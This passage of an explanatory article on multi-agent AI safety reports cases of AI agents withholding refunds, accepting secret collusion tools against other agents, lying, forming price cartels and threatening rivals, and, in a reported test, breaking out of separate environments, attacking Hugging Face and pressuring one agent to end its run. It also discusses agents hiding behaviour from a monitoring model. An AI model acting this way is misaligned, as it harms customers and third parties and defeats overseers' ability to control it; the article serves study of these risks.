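A high score did not require this conduct. Sol paid about $109 per run in refunds and finished first, while Opus 5 paid about $1.42. Paying as much as Sol would have reduced Opus 5's balance by roughly 1.5%. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) because there was no clear penalty.

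Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, says it is unclear whether the models realise they are in an experiment. If they treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed, they might behave better with real customers and suppliers. The results also come from only a few runs, so small differences between models mean little.

### Secret alliances in Cleanup

Agents can harm the rest of a group more effectively when some of them coordinate in private. To study this, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) adapted the game Cleanup for language models in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Four agents share a grid they can all see. Each can move, collect apples, clean, stay still or zap an adjacent agent, which freezes that agent for five steps.

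The researchers offered an agent one of two tools: a private message channel or a series of strategic hints that only its users would see. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. If the agent accepted, it had to choose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. The researchers did not tell the other two agents. The tools changed what the two allies could see, but not the rules of the game or anyone's rewards.

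Each sequence had 20 games of 30 steps, and the researchers ran it with three random seeds. They offered the message channel at game 5 and the hints at game 10. The agents ran on four small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Condition | Equality of total rewards |
|---|---|
| No tool | 0.937 |
| Secret hints | 0.786 |
| Secret message channel | 0.670 |

After the tools became active, the excluded agents' scores largely stopped rising, while the allies continued to collect apples. The excluded agents also almost stopped cleaning and zapping. This is probably because they spent much of their time frozen, since one hit freezes an agent for five of the game's 30 steps and a frozen agent cannot retaliate.

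In the table, the message channel looks more harmful than the hints, but the difference may come from timing. The equality score covers all 20 games, including those before the tool was active. In a rough calculation that is not in the paper, all four agents earn equally until the tool becomes active, after which the two allies earn as before and the other two earn nothing. Equality over the 20 games is then 0.70 if the tool becomes active after five games and 0.83 if it becomes active after ten. This gap is about as large as the one in the experiment, so both tools may have excluded the other agents almost completely.

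The hints also make it less clear that the agents chose to harm anyone. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game that the researchers also tested, the hints told allies to challenge the other players and not each other. An agent that did so was following an instruction, although it was free to refuse the tool. Agents using the message channel had to work out their own plans. In Liar's Bar, they used about three quarters of their messages to agree not to challenge each other, and the share of turns on which they challenged anyone fell from 97.6% to 30.7%.

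### What the instructions explain

A language-model agent knows about a score only through the text it receives, unless developers also use the score to train it. To separate the effect of describing a score from that of ordering the agent to maximise it, Zeng and Rudzicz removed the order but kept the rules and scoring. All eight open models they tested accepted the secret tools as often as before. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the message channel, but it accepted the hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%. DeepSeek-R1 had always accepted both, but now accepted the channel 68% of the time and the hints 24% of the time.

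The order therefore partly explains the behaviour of some models but does not explain that of others. The wording of the offer had a larger effect. The following table shows how often five of the twelve models accepted the message channel.

| Model | Offer says the tool is secret and unfair | Neutral description | Offer raises ethical concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |
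| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only two models refused the tool when it was described as unfair, and both often accepted it when it was described neutrally, though still as private and exclusive. More recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. A sentence about ethics stopped most of the larger models from accepting, but the researchers point out that someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include one.

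The agents in Vending-Bench 2 had more forceful instructions. BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, which an agent might reasonably take as permission to bend the rules. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Petersson argues that an ordinary business aim can make misconduct attractive even when nobody asks for it. For example, someone who evades tax without being caught keeps more money.

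Both explanations could be right for Vending-Bench, but forceful wording cannot explain Anthropic's backend experiment, where the agents had a routine technical task. The orders created the conflict because the agents could not all carry them out, and the agents decided how to handle it. Different models handled it very differently, so how developers built and trained them must explain much of their behavior.

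### What earlier training explains

None of these experiments changed a training reward, so they cannot show which reward would have prevented the harm. The closest thing to a test of training is a change Anthropic made between two of its models.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic introduced new training. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and training to resist hostile agents. It left both out when training Claude Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson the behaviour disappeared.

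Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, and showed none of the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour Andon Labs had seen before. The model also earned less, both alone and in the Arena. A commentary on Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that the model was somewhat weaker in adversarial situations, probably because of missing training.

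This is some of the best evidence that agents trained to cope with hostile opponents may become hostile themselves, a worry the humanoid contests left unresolved. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic dropped two kinds of training at once and successive models differ in other ways. The improvement also did not last across the model family. Andon Labs found that Fable 5, tested in June 2026 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

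Leaving hostile opponents out of training is therefore not enough to produce an agent that can neither cheat others nor be cheated. GT Sophy's designers faced a similar problem when they chose its training opponents.

### Three ways to reward agents that train together

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects AI companies to train models in larger and more complex groups as they prepare the models for larger tasks. He distinguishes three kinds of training by the problems each might cause.

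- Fully cooperative training rewards agents for a shared result. The agents may learn to defer to the group too readily, and to communicate in ways that people find hard to follow.
- Relative training rewards each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed. This gives agents a reason to claim credit for others' work, let others do the work, or hide their own contributions so that nobody can take them.
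- Competitive training rewards each agent for its own success against others. Agents may learn to exploit rivals, seek power over them and hold on to their current goals more firmly, which could make them harder for people to correct.

These are predictions, although each resembles something smaller agents did in earlier cases. For instance, the altruistic groups in Harvest produced large harvests that only a few members ate.

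An invented example shows how each reward would affect a conflict like the one over the backend. Three agents have incompatible tasks, and the one that completes its task gets 10 points. Each agent can either stop and let a human choose which agent proceeds, or fight. If all three stop, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. If any agents fight, one of the fighters wins at random, and each fighter loses 1 point for every agent in the fight, including itself.

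| Other agents that fight | Return from stopping | Return from fighting | Others' combined loss if this agent fights | Penalty weight needed to deter fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 9 | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| One | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.06 |

An agent rewarded only for its own task does better by fighting than by stopping, whatever the other two do. Yet each agent gets 0.3 if all three fight and 3.3 if all three stop, which makes the game a social dilemma. An agent gains most from fighting when the others have stopped, because a single lockout then wins it the whole prize. This may help explain why an agent that acts quickly can settle a conflict by force before any negotiation begins.

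A relative reward, which is an agent's own return minus the others' average, raises the agent's gain from fighting alone from 5.7 to 9, because it scores 0 when everyone stops fighting and 9 when it alone fights.

If the reward is the total of all three returns, an agent does better if it stops fighting, but only slightly better when the others have already stopped. If one agent then locks the others out, the total falls only from 10 to 9, because an agent still completes a task. A harm penalty with a weight above 0.85 deters fighting in all three rows. The penalty covers only the loss that an agent's own fighting adds, so the agent can still win if the human chooses it.

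None of these rewards accounts for the people who own the backend, so if a fight takes their service offline, the outage doesn't affect the agents' returns. Deducting 5 points from each fighter for a broken service would lower the return from fighting in every row, but a lone fighter would still come out slightly ahead, with 4 points instead of 3.3.

Training would also need a way to detect harm. Anderson warns that adding another language model to penalise bad behaviour won't be enough. As long as the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents will have an incentive to do it less visibly or to collude in hiding it from that model. Sony's early rules for deciding who caused a crash failed for the same reason.

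### Giving up a task for the group

A reward that made agents more considerate of one another could create a different problem if it made them too willing to serve the group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found ways to communicate between environments that were meant to be separate. They improvised a message board, shared discoveries, and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information that could help with their tasks.

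Some of the agents gave up their own chance of success for the others. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) retells a case, documented by the research organisation METR, in which an agent questioned whether an experiment was worth the rest of its running time. Other agents repeatedly urged it to go ahead, and it eventually agreed, although the experiment would effectively end its run.

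Whether the other agents harmed this one by persuading it to stop depends on how OpenAI rewarded them in training. If each agent's return depended only on its own task, they did harm it, even though they never blocked or disabled it. If the agents shared a return, persuading it to stop may have been a useful contribution.

Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations:

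1. Developers train models to be agreeable, so a model may give in to repeated pressure from other agents.
2. Models learn from human writing, which is full of examples of solidarity and sacrifice.
3. Some training rewards a group of agents for a shared result, so giving up one agent's task can raise the reward.

Rubin presents these as hypotheses. Anderson reports that OpenAI itself gives an important role to training models as subagents, which carry out tasks under another agent's direction. He considers this less worrying than the alternative, that models learned to band together because it helps them succeed at many kinds of tasks. Some agents also justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it.

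The incident is weak evidence about how agents in ordinary use would behave. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. Anderson adds that the agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to persuade than others.

A reward for total welfare would encourage this kind of sharing and sacrifice, but it would not count the losses of Hugging Face, the main victim.
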